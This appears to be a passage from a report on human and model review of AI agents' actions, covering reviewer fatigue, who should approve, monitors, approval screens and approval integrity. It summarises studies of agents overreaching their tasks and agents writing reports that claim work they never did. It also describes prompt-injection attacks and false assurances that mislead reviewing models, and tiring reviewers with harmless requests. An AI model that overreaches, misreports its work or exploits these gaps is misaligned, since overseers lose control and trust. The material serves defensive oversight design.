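The cost rule treats the reviewer's miss rate as fixed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examined what happens if that rate rises with the number of requests the reviewer has to read.

The study used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and chose hard cases. They included 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, 23 disguised attacks, and 16 actions that looked alarming, 12 of which were harmless. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small language model, Anthropic's Haiku, gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan then assigned a cost to each outcome.

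| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs automatically | Cost if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, the cheapest policy was to send nearly everything to a person. The scorer could catch every dangerous action only by escalating almost all the safe ones too. A stronger model, Sonnet, did slightly better and could safely release a small share of the actions. Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1 and says that a milder one would change the result. The table also assumes that the person always decides correctly, and it leaves out automatic refusal, which looked best for the store's flagged requests.

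The second test measured how far reviewers agree on what is risky. Turan gave the same 125 actions to a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance, each a persona played by a language model. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47). It called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Some of this disagreement was built in, since the instructions gave the personas different attitudes to risk. The figure doesn't measure how far an organisation's own staff would agree, but it is a reminder that Turan's labels are one person's judgement.

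The third test simulated reviewer fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, each further action lowers her chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she reaches that minimum at the 65th action. Turan varied the share of actions sent to her and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because the scorer released them or because she approved them.

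| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything did worse than escalating 64–72% for all three reviewers. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. If a reviewer tired more slowly, or recovered after a break, the best share could be much closer to 100%. The percentages also reflect the test set, in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. In the store's stream, where 2 in 1,000 requests are harmful, a gate that escalated 64% would overwhelm its reviewers with honest requests. The simulation is still useful because it shows how an unnecessary escalation can cost more than the $4 in the store's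 calculation, by making the reviewer worse at the requests that follow. Someone who wants a harmful request approved can exploit this by sending many harmless ones first to tire the reviewer.

### What reviewers do in practice

Approval rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineering post reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but a careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

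The experiment in the same announcement is better evidence because it had a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

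Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a destructive command could not harm their own work, and people guarding their own files might take more care. Even so, the 86% miss rate is far worse than the 20% in the store's example, and under the store's costs a reviewer who misses that many harmful requests is not worth paying for at any level of risk. The decline during the session is only part of the problem, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, before a long run of prompts could have tired them.

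In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the automatic check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of misuse, which suggest what happens outside experiments. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request, for instance because a short command ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Some reports belong to both groups. Because the collection includes only misuse, it can't show how often approval prompts prevented harm.

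For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they are.

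The survey is more useful as a guide to what people want to see. Three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider system rights, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all were comfortable with read-only access. A gate that interrupts people only for requests to write, delete or gain wider rights would match the care they already take, although read-only access can also do harm if the data is secret.

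Even careful people miss errors in work that appears to be correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read and test the code for as long as they liked. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

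This also applies to trust scores, because a good score is much like a passed check. When the researchers let the agent fail visibly, participants became alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for varying task difficulty, but the numbers are small, and the result needs repeating with more people before anyone relies on it.

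Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% for those who reviewed each action.

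Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. They themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Yan's two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the reason for the gap. But it is evidence against the idea that people judge badly only because they get too many prompts, since eleven in a sitting is not many.

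### Rare targets

The rarity of bad requests may matter as much as fatigue. In visual search experiments, people look for a target in a cluttered picture, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a find. Reading a refund request is a different task, and the effect may be weaker there. But Anthropic's experiment similarly put one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones, and most testers approved it.

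A scorer can help by concentrating harmful requests in the group it flags. At the store, a person who reads only flagged requests sees a harmful one about forty times as often as someone who reads requests at random. This is an argument against having staff read a large random share of all requests to catch what the scorer missed.

The cost rule, however, gives the reviewer a queue in which harmful requests are rare. If the store automatically refuses everything above a risk of 1.5%, the requests left for its reviewer all have a risk between 0.125% and 1.5%. At most about one in 67 is harmful, and she may read for hours without meeting one. Her miss rate on that queue is probably higher than on a queue where one request in twelve is harmful. If it rises to 50%, the rule would send her only requests with a risk between 0.2% and 0.6%. The organisation should therefore measure her miss rate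 on the actual queue. Ways to do this are covered with the remedies for inattention.

### One person's workload

The first limit is reviewers' time. At a labour cost of $30 an hour, the $4 review takes eight minutes, so one person can decide at most 60 requests in an eight-hour day without a break. The store's 218 flagged requests would occupy almost four people. Reviewers under pressure will work faster, but this saves money overall only if they remain reasonably accurate. A 30-second glance costs 25 cents. For a request with a 0.4% risk and a possible loss of $5,000, the glance is better than the eight-minute review only if it misses fewer than about 39% of harmful requests.

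It is unknown how many of those 60 decisions would be good. Turan's capacities of 10, 25 and 50 actions are inputs to a simulation. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, but they had done badly from the start, and the prompts interrupted their other work. A specialist who only reviews refunds might judge well for much longer, or might start approving by habit.

Even a small rise in the reviewer's miss rate can matter. Suppose the store wants a person to read every flagged request and is considering Yang's language-model judge, which would flag about 0.9 more harmful requests and about 670 more harmless ones a day than the rules alone. If the reviewer misses 20% of harmful requests, the additional catches save about $3,700 a day and the additional reviews and wrongful refusals cost about $3,300, so the judge saves slightly more than it costs. But the longer queue could make the reviewer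 less accurate on every request in it. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 20.5%, the store loses another $500 a day, and the judge costs more than it saves.

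## Who should make the decision?

Most of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined leave approval to the user who gave the agent its task. The store can't do this with refunds, because that user is usually the customer who wants the money. The other candidates are an administrator, a security analyst, the owner of the affected money or data, two people together, and a second AI model.

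| Decider | What they know | What they may decide | What they gain from a yes | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who gave the task | what they meant | matters that affect only their own files, money or account | the task gets done | the user, if the loss is theirs |
| Administrator | the systems and the company's rules | what any agent may do | fewer complaints | the administrator, for the rule |
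| Security analyst | signs of attack across many sessions | whether to block or freeze | almost nothing | the analyst, mainly for harm let through |
| Owner of the money or data | what a loss would mean | whether to accept that loss | depends on their targets | the owner |
| Two people | both views, if they check separately | what neither may decide alone | little, if one has no stake | both, so possibly neither |
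| Second AI model | the record of the session | whatever its operator delegates | nothing of its own | the organisation that runs it |

### The human candidates

Only the user knows what she meant. An instruction such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change, and Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't supply information the user never gave. They cite work in which agents that could ask users for clarification had up to 74% more success with their tasks than agents that couldn't. But a user's intention doesn't determine what she is entitled to. The customer can confirm that she wants the $180 on her new card, but not that the store owes it to her. The user is the natural reviewer when a mistake would damage only her own things, as when a developer's coding agent edits his own project.

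Administrators decide before any request arrives, by setting limits on what an agent may do. OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex internally describes a network policy that lets the agent reach expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic lets an organisation list the code repositories, storage areas and internet domains it trusts, so that Claude Code's automatic check stops blocking routine work. Administrators can judge such lists well but know nothing about the facts of an individual case, such as a cracked coffee machine. They may also be tempted to make the lists too long, because complaints about blocked work arrive the same day, while the harm from an overlong list may appear months later in another department.

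A security analyst can see that one device has been used to request refunds on twelve accounts, which neither the customer nor a service clerk would notice. But an approved fraud appears in the analyst's figures, while a wrongful refusal, which costs the store $20 in the running example, appears in customer service's. Analysts will therefore tend to refuse too many refunds unless somebody also counts their wrongful refusals.

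The owner of the affected money or data has the best reason to weigh both kinds of mistake. This is the manager whose budget pays for a refund, or the account holder when someone asks to change the email address on a customer's account. The store can send its question to the old address, so that a thief who made the request can't answer it unless he also controls that mailbox. *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, an article in the trade publication ITPro, recommends a similar arrangement for invoices. The agent may settle small differences, but a change to a supplier's bank details may need a separate verification process that the agent doesn't control.

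A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the store requires two approvals for a request with a 1% risk and a possible loss of $5,000. Each reviewer costs $4, misses 20% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4% of harmful requests, and the expected cost falls from about $15 with one reviewer to about $12 with two. If the second reviewer catches only half of what the first one misses, the expected cost is about $15 again, so the extra review gains nothing. This is likely when the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or when both read the same score and summary. Instead, one could check the photographs of the damage while the other checks the account's history.

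### Wanting the task done and checking it

Separation of duties means that the same person can't both request and approve a sensitive action. Accountants have long applied it to payments, so that the clerk who enters an invoice can't also release the money. Fraud then takes two people, and someone with no stake in an honest mistake has a chance to catch it.

An agent's user usually also oversees it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users pursue their own goals with the agent while assessing the safety of each step and foreseeing its consequences. They trace this oversight to three older roles: the pilot who must prevent accidents, the officer who must authorise the use of a weapon, and the person whose corrections train a machine-learning system. Refusing a step delays the user's own work, while the harm from a bad approval may fall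 on strangers.

Their remedies include role separation, so that the overseer doesn't benefit from the approved output, and incentive alignment, which means removing targets that discourage careful checking. The store needs both. A clerk who didn't request the refund is still a poor judge of it if her bonus depends on how many tickets she closes, since approving is quicker than investigating.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend separation partly because it still works when the overseer's alertness and judgement decline. They also warn that if a developer treats approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them, a tired user's quick approvals will reward whatever was easy to approve, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. Their position paper reports no test of whether separated reviewers catch more problems.

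An outside approver, however, doesn't know what the user meant and may take hours to answer, which is too slow for each small step of a coding session. A workable rule is to let users approve changes that affect only their own property. A developer can approve changes to her own copy of a program, while a colleague approves their inclusion in the shared version. By default, Anthropic's automatic check in Claude Code stops the agent from approving its own pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and from merging one that no human has approved. The documented rule doesn't require this human to be someone other than the developer who set the task, so a company that wants two people involved has to require that itself.

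### When users write the rules

Setting limits before a task starts may not work better than judging actions during it. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules let more overreaching actions through than people who approved each action. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised an agent through the same scripted day, on which it sorted the inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Seven of its actions went beyond this task, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

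One group decided on every action. A second group wrote rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically. For a third group, a language model had already allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached.

| | Approve every action | Model checks first | Own standing rules |
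|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After Yan adjusted for the actions and their order, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group late in the study, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 participants recruited before that change, people with rules blocked 25 points less than people who approved each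 action, though only 16 of the 94 were in the rules group.

The rules left most decisions to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Across the group, the agent attempted 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199, approving 133 and refusing 66.

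The many "ask" rules explain why the policies didn't help much, but not why this group did worse than people with no rules. The difference arose at the prompts, where the rule writers approved 133 of 199 actions (67%). At the first group's approval rate of 40.3%, they would have approved about 80 and blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the first group did. The selection of actions that reached the prompts doesn't seem to explain the difference. At the first group's rate, the rule writers would have approved about 99 of all 245 actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199, the approval rate at the prompts would have been 50%, still well below 67%.

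Yan's data can't show why rule writers approved more often. They may have assumed that whatever reached them had already passed a filter, or felt that writing the rules was precaution enough. Before the task, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" was later prompted to approve such an action, and did so in 24 of them. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so an organisation can't rely on users' sense of control to reveal weak protection.

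Participants had good reasons to choose "ask". The $35 ride to the airport was part of the task and the $12 travel insurance was not, but one spending rule covered both, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the insurance. For private information, "never" would not have hindered the task, because the task needed none. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Rules tied to a recipient or an amount might work better, but Yan didn't test them.

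Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, but a user may decide on the spot that she would like a lounge pass. All 31 rule writers who received a prompt about an unrequested call to the airport approved it, as did 88% of the people in the first group. Approvals to read private messages are harder to explain as a change of mind, and they rose from 35% in the first group to 74% among rule writers. But the simulation didn't use real messages or money, which may have made all three groups more willing to approve requests.

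Outside the laboratory, people also make the opposite mistake. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had given it standing permission to run every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Claude Code suspends such broad permissions while its automatic check is on.

A firm rule also works only if the software recognises what the rule covers. Yan built a separate system in which a language model sorted an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its errors.

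### A second model as the reviewer

In Yan's experiment, sorting was most accurate in the group with a model, because the model escalated every overreaching action, but users approved 46% of those actions. If the model had refused all ten actions it escalated, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three of the eleven actions the task required. Commercial coding agents have moved towards letting a model decide. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the working agent's permissions stay the same when Codex's reviewing model replaces the user. Claude Code's automatic check is now the default, but organisations that use Anthropic's set-up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

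Trębacz and colleagues justify using a separate reviewing model by the principle of separation of duties. Training the working agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewing model only decides whether an action should run, which also makes its decisions easier to test. When it refuses, it gives the working agent a reason, and in more than half of these cases the agent then finds an acceptable way to continue.

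The reviewing model approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved in March 2026. It therefore seldom blocks requests that staff would allow, but if they were approving by reflex, agreement with them isn't evidence of good judgement. In constructed test cases, the model refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent exceeded its task and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt-injection attack. The second figure fell to 90.2% when all attack types were included, though OpenAI's researchers considered most of the additional misses minor. They also found ways to mislead the model into approving commands. The model never sees what the agent does inside its permitted area, so it offers little protection against an agent that hides its purpose.

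Claude Code restricts what its reviewing model reads, which limits what can mislead it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It doesn't receive tool results, so hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. This partly answers an objection from Wang and colleagues, who warn that an attacker able to manipulate one model may manipulate the model guarding it. But the reviewer also can't use those results to check the agent's account. In the store, it would see a proposed refund without the order record that the agent had looked up.

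The reviewer's authority comes from the user. To clear a block on a force-push, which overwrites the history of shared code, the user has to name the branch. Telling Claude Code "you can force-push" isn't enough, and her approval normally covers only that one action. If she says "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction stays in place even if the agent believes she has finished. But the reviewer reads such instructions from the conversation each time, so one can be lost when the program shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

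This borrowed authority is the main obstacle to using the same design for refunds. Codex's reviewer also approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them. This is reasonable when the user is a developer working on her own files, but an unknown customer's request is itself in doubt, so the reviewing model has to take its authority from the store's policy and records.

A model reviewer may also trust the other software in the chain too easily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) covered eleven language model configurations and 916 pairs of short C and C++ functions, each made up of a version with a security flaw and a repaired version. The models had to identify which functions were vulnerable. The code came with notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true, and others were false assurances that a missing check existed or false alarms that an existing check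 was missing.

False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by as much as 19 percentage points. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but as few as 28% of the false assurances. Yet when asked directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could have caught most false assurances but usually didn't look. Two of the eleven models hardly reacted to false assurances in the first tests, in part because they called most functions vulnerable anyway.

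Liu and Gao tested code audits, so the size of the effect for refunds is unknown. But a reviewing model that reads "identity verified" or "trust score 92" may accept it without checking, in which case the second check adds little to the first. Telling the model to be sceptical does not reliably prevent this. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first trial, but the gain on new functions, from 38% to 45%, could have been chance. Checking each claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On 300 unseen pairs, it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, though that gain could also have been chance. The store could do the equivalent by checking "identity verified" against the login records before the reviewing model sees it.

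### Admitting people instead of requests

Sometimes a request reveals little, and who sent it matters more. A hospital's security team and a criminal could ask the same question about how to exploit a flaw in a web server. OpenAI has therefore restricted who can use the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the model it began releasing in September 2026. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

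Admitting a tester is a different decision from approving a request. The person who admits a tester judges identity, employer and purpose once, usually from documents and without a queue of waiting requests. A mistake in admission is more serious, because a wrongly admitted person can make thousands of requests before anyone notices. Anyone who steals an admitted person's password also gets the same access. Whoever admits people should therefore set an expiry date on access and be able to withdraw it quickly.

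The approval gate is still needed after admission, because an honest person's agent can still misbehave. In Yan's scripted day, the agent exceeded its task without any attacker. The store could admit established business customers after a credit check and let their refunds pass up to a higher limit, while still holding changes to their bank details for approval. The credit check shows that the customer is probably honest, but not that a particular message came from them.

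### Who takes the blame

Naming a human decider also determines who will be blamed for a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

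Elish draws on accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a light on the control panel indicated that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. In another of her cases, the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots had little practice at flying by hand in those conditions. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish objects that they received far more of the responsibility than their control over the situation justified.

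The store's reviewer could easily end up in the same position. She didn't choose the threshold or the scorer, and she can't see how the score was calculated. If she approves a fraudulent address change after eight minutes with a reassuring number on the screen, the log will show her name but probably not that of the manager who set the threshold. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the invoicing-software company Basware, says in ITPro's article that employees with a long queue and little explanation will click through and take the blame.

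Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make wants every important AI workflow to have one human owner with the power to change or suspend it. She tells ITPro, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." A committee with no named owner can let a failing agent run for weeks because each member expects another to stop it. A reviewer who knows that no one will ask about her decisions also has less reason to make them carefully.

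The two positions conflict only if the named person lacks control. Hvizdalova's owner can switch the agent off, whereas Elish's operator has to work with a system that others designed. Wilczek similarly holds the executive who approves an agent's role responsible for that design, and the employee responsible for a decision she is "genuinely able to make". None of these arguments is based on measurements. ITPro's sources are mostly executives at companies that sell business software, and Elish's cases show how blame was distributed, but not whether more or less blame would make operators more careful.

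It would be sensible for the store to record two names with each approval. The reviewer is responsible for the evidence she could check, such as the order and the photographs. The head of customer service is responsible for the threshold, the time allowed per case and the reviewer's freedom to refuse. A court might not accept this division, but it gives the manager a reason to care about the reviewer's working conditions. If the address change that cost $5,000 had a safe score and nothing else on the reviewer's screen suggested a problem, the manager is responsible for the loss.

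## What does the reviewer need to see?

The information a reviewer needs depends on the question they have to answer. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* distinguishes two cases. In the "evaluator pattern", the reviewer judges whether the agent's recommendation is correct, as when a clerk at the store checks the agent's conclusion that the return policy covers a cracked tank. In the "gate pattern", the agent proposes a risky action, such as paying out $180, and the reviewer decides whether to allow it.

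For evaluator reviews, AWS recommends showing the agent's confidence in its own output, because a low figure suggests the recommendation may be wrong. It considers that figure less useful at a gate, since the agent wouldn't have proposed an action it thought was wrong. A reviewer at a gate should instead see signals that don't come from the agent, such as a policy check, a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, or a warning that the request looks like an attack.

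### Is the agent's own confidence worth showing?

AWS's reason for distrusting the agent's confidence at a gate seems to apply to recommendations too. An agent rarely recommends an answer it rates as probably wrong, so its stated confidence will usually be high. It can still help if it tends to be higher for good recommendations than for bad ones, which researchers can measure.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished attempt and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column gives the chance that a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

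| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success | Successes ranked above failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models gave estimates that were far too optimistic and barely separated successes from failures. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better. Estimates made before the agent had written any code were slightly better at ranking successes above failures (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), though the differences may be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible finished solution raised the reviewing model's estimates, and it could raise a person's confidence too.

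Other results are more favourable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found stated confidence well above the true success rate, but considers the figures usable for ranking cases. It attributes the overconfidence to agents justifying actions they have already chosen. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent by rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the ranking measure rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But in two of the three, a formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained agent. The store should therefore compare its agent's confidence with outcomes in its own cases before showing it.

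A written objection may be more useful to a human reviewer than a percentage, because the reviewer can check the objection but has no way to check the number. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before estimating the chance that an attempt was correct, its overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad attempts, so they were no better at separating the two. But in one task, where a one-line fix turned out to be wrong, the ordinary review gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting review gave it 25% and identified a problem: another part of the program would leave out the new field.

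AWS's own instructions partly undermine the distinction it draws. For evaluator reviews, AWS tells developers to set up the contextual grounding check, which scores output against source material and doesn't rely on the agent's rating of itself. At an approval gate, even a perfectly accurate confidence score wouldn't show whether a request should be approved, because an agent that has followed a thief's hidden instruction may be right that the refund will go through.

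### A harmless request that completes a forbidden task

Sometimes a reviewer needs to see more than the pending action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The reviewer can tell that sending the file would break the user's restriction only by looking at the earlier steps.

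The researchers designed a screen for such cases on four principles:

1. Restate what the user asked for. The screen quotes "summary totals only" word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action. The tool, the file and the recipient come from the system's record of the call, and the system checks them again if anything changes after the review.
3. Put the consequence together. A statement just above the buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.
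4. Let the reviewer check every claim. The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

A monitor outside the agent supplies these facts. It records each tool call and tracks where each file came from, so a new file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to make it. A file containing only totals would also trace back to the raw rows, which is one reason the fourth principle matters. The reviewer has to be able to open the event and see whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

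### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media communities. Each person used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. Participants rated their own workload, with higher figures meaning more effort.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload |
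|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts as the log screen, arranged by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Harmful approvals fell by 31 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, and harmless ones by only 6, so the people with fuller screens were better at telling the two apart. They also took roughly twice as long to decide and had a much higher workload. Some of the fall in harmful approvals could still come from people refusing more.

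Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last two screens contain the same facts, so any difference between them comes from the arrangement. After adjustment for the type of task and other factors, the arranged screen led to 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals than the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the data are compatible with no effect. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory. With 20 people per screen, the other figures are rough as well.

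The arranged screen also worked poorly when the violation depended on a chain through several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that the agent made from a second file, which it had made from a third.

Half the requests shown to the volunteers were harmful, so the study can't show how well the screens work when bad requests are as rare as they are at the store. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When the researchers withheld some of the records it relied on, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 of 80 with full records. When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees an ordinary-looking screen with no warning. The volunteers saw only correct statements, and nobody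 has yet tested whether reviewers notice wrong or incomplete ones.

### The recorded action, not the agent's account of it

An agent's own explanation of its request is not enough for the reviewer, because it can leave out actions or claim ones that never happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is expected, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, some claims had no basis in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files, and another reported creating a request to merge code when it had only looked at existing records.

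The researchers checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching couldn't settle, and found no supporting action for 63. The share among all claims is probably lower. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. A reviewer who relies on the report is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent has done something unexpected. The data cover only coding agents, but a refund agent could also write "identity confirmed" without having looked anything up.

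The approval screen should show the tool call, with the amount, the order number and the destination card, and the program should fetch the order record and photographs directly from the store's systems. A log can mislead if it records only what the agent attempted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pizza-ordering task in which a web-browsing agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. One participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Once a refund has gone out, the reviewer needs to see the payment system's status, not the agent's note that it called the refund tool.

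### An approval covers one exact action

Accurately showing the reviewer an action is of little use if the action can change after they approve it. According to *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), the approval in most agent systems is a click or a log entry that the program carrying out the action never checks. A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the item she saw.

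Their design stores each approval with a hash of the approved item, a short code computed from the item's content that changes if the content changes. The record also identifies the policy version in force and the evidence the reviewer saw. Just before the action runs, a separate program uses the record to check that the agent went through the required approval to reach this point, that the policy version is the same, that the item still matches its hash, and that any reused or automatic decision met the conditions for reuse. If any check fails, the action doesn't run.

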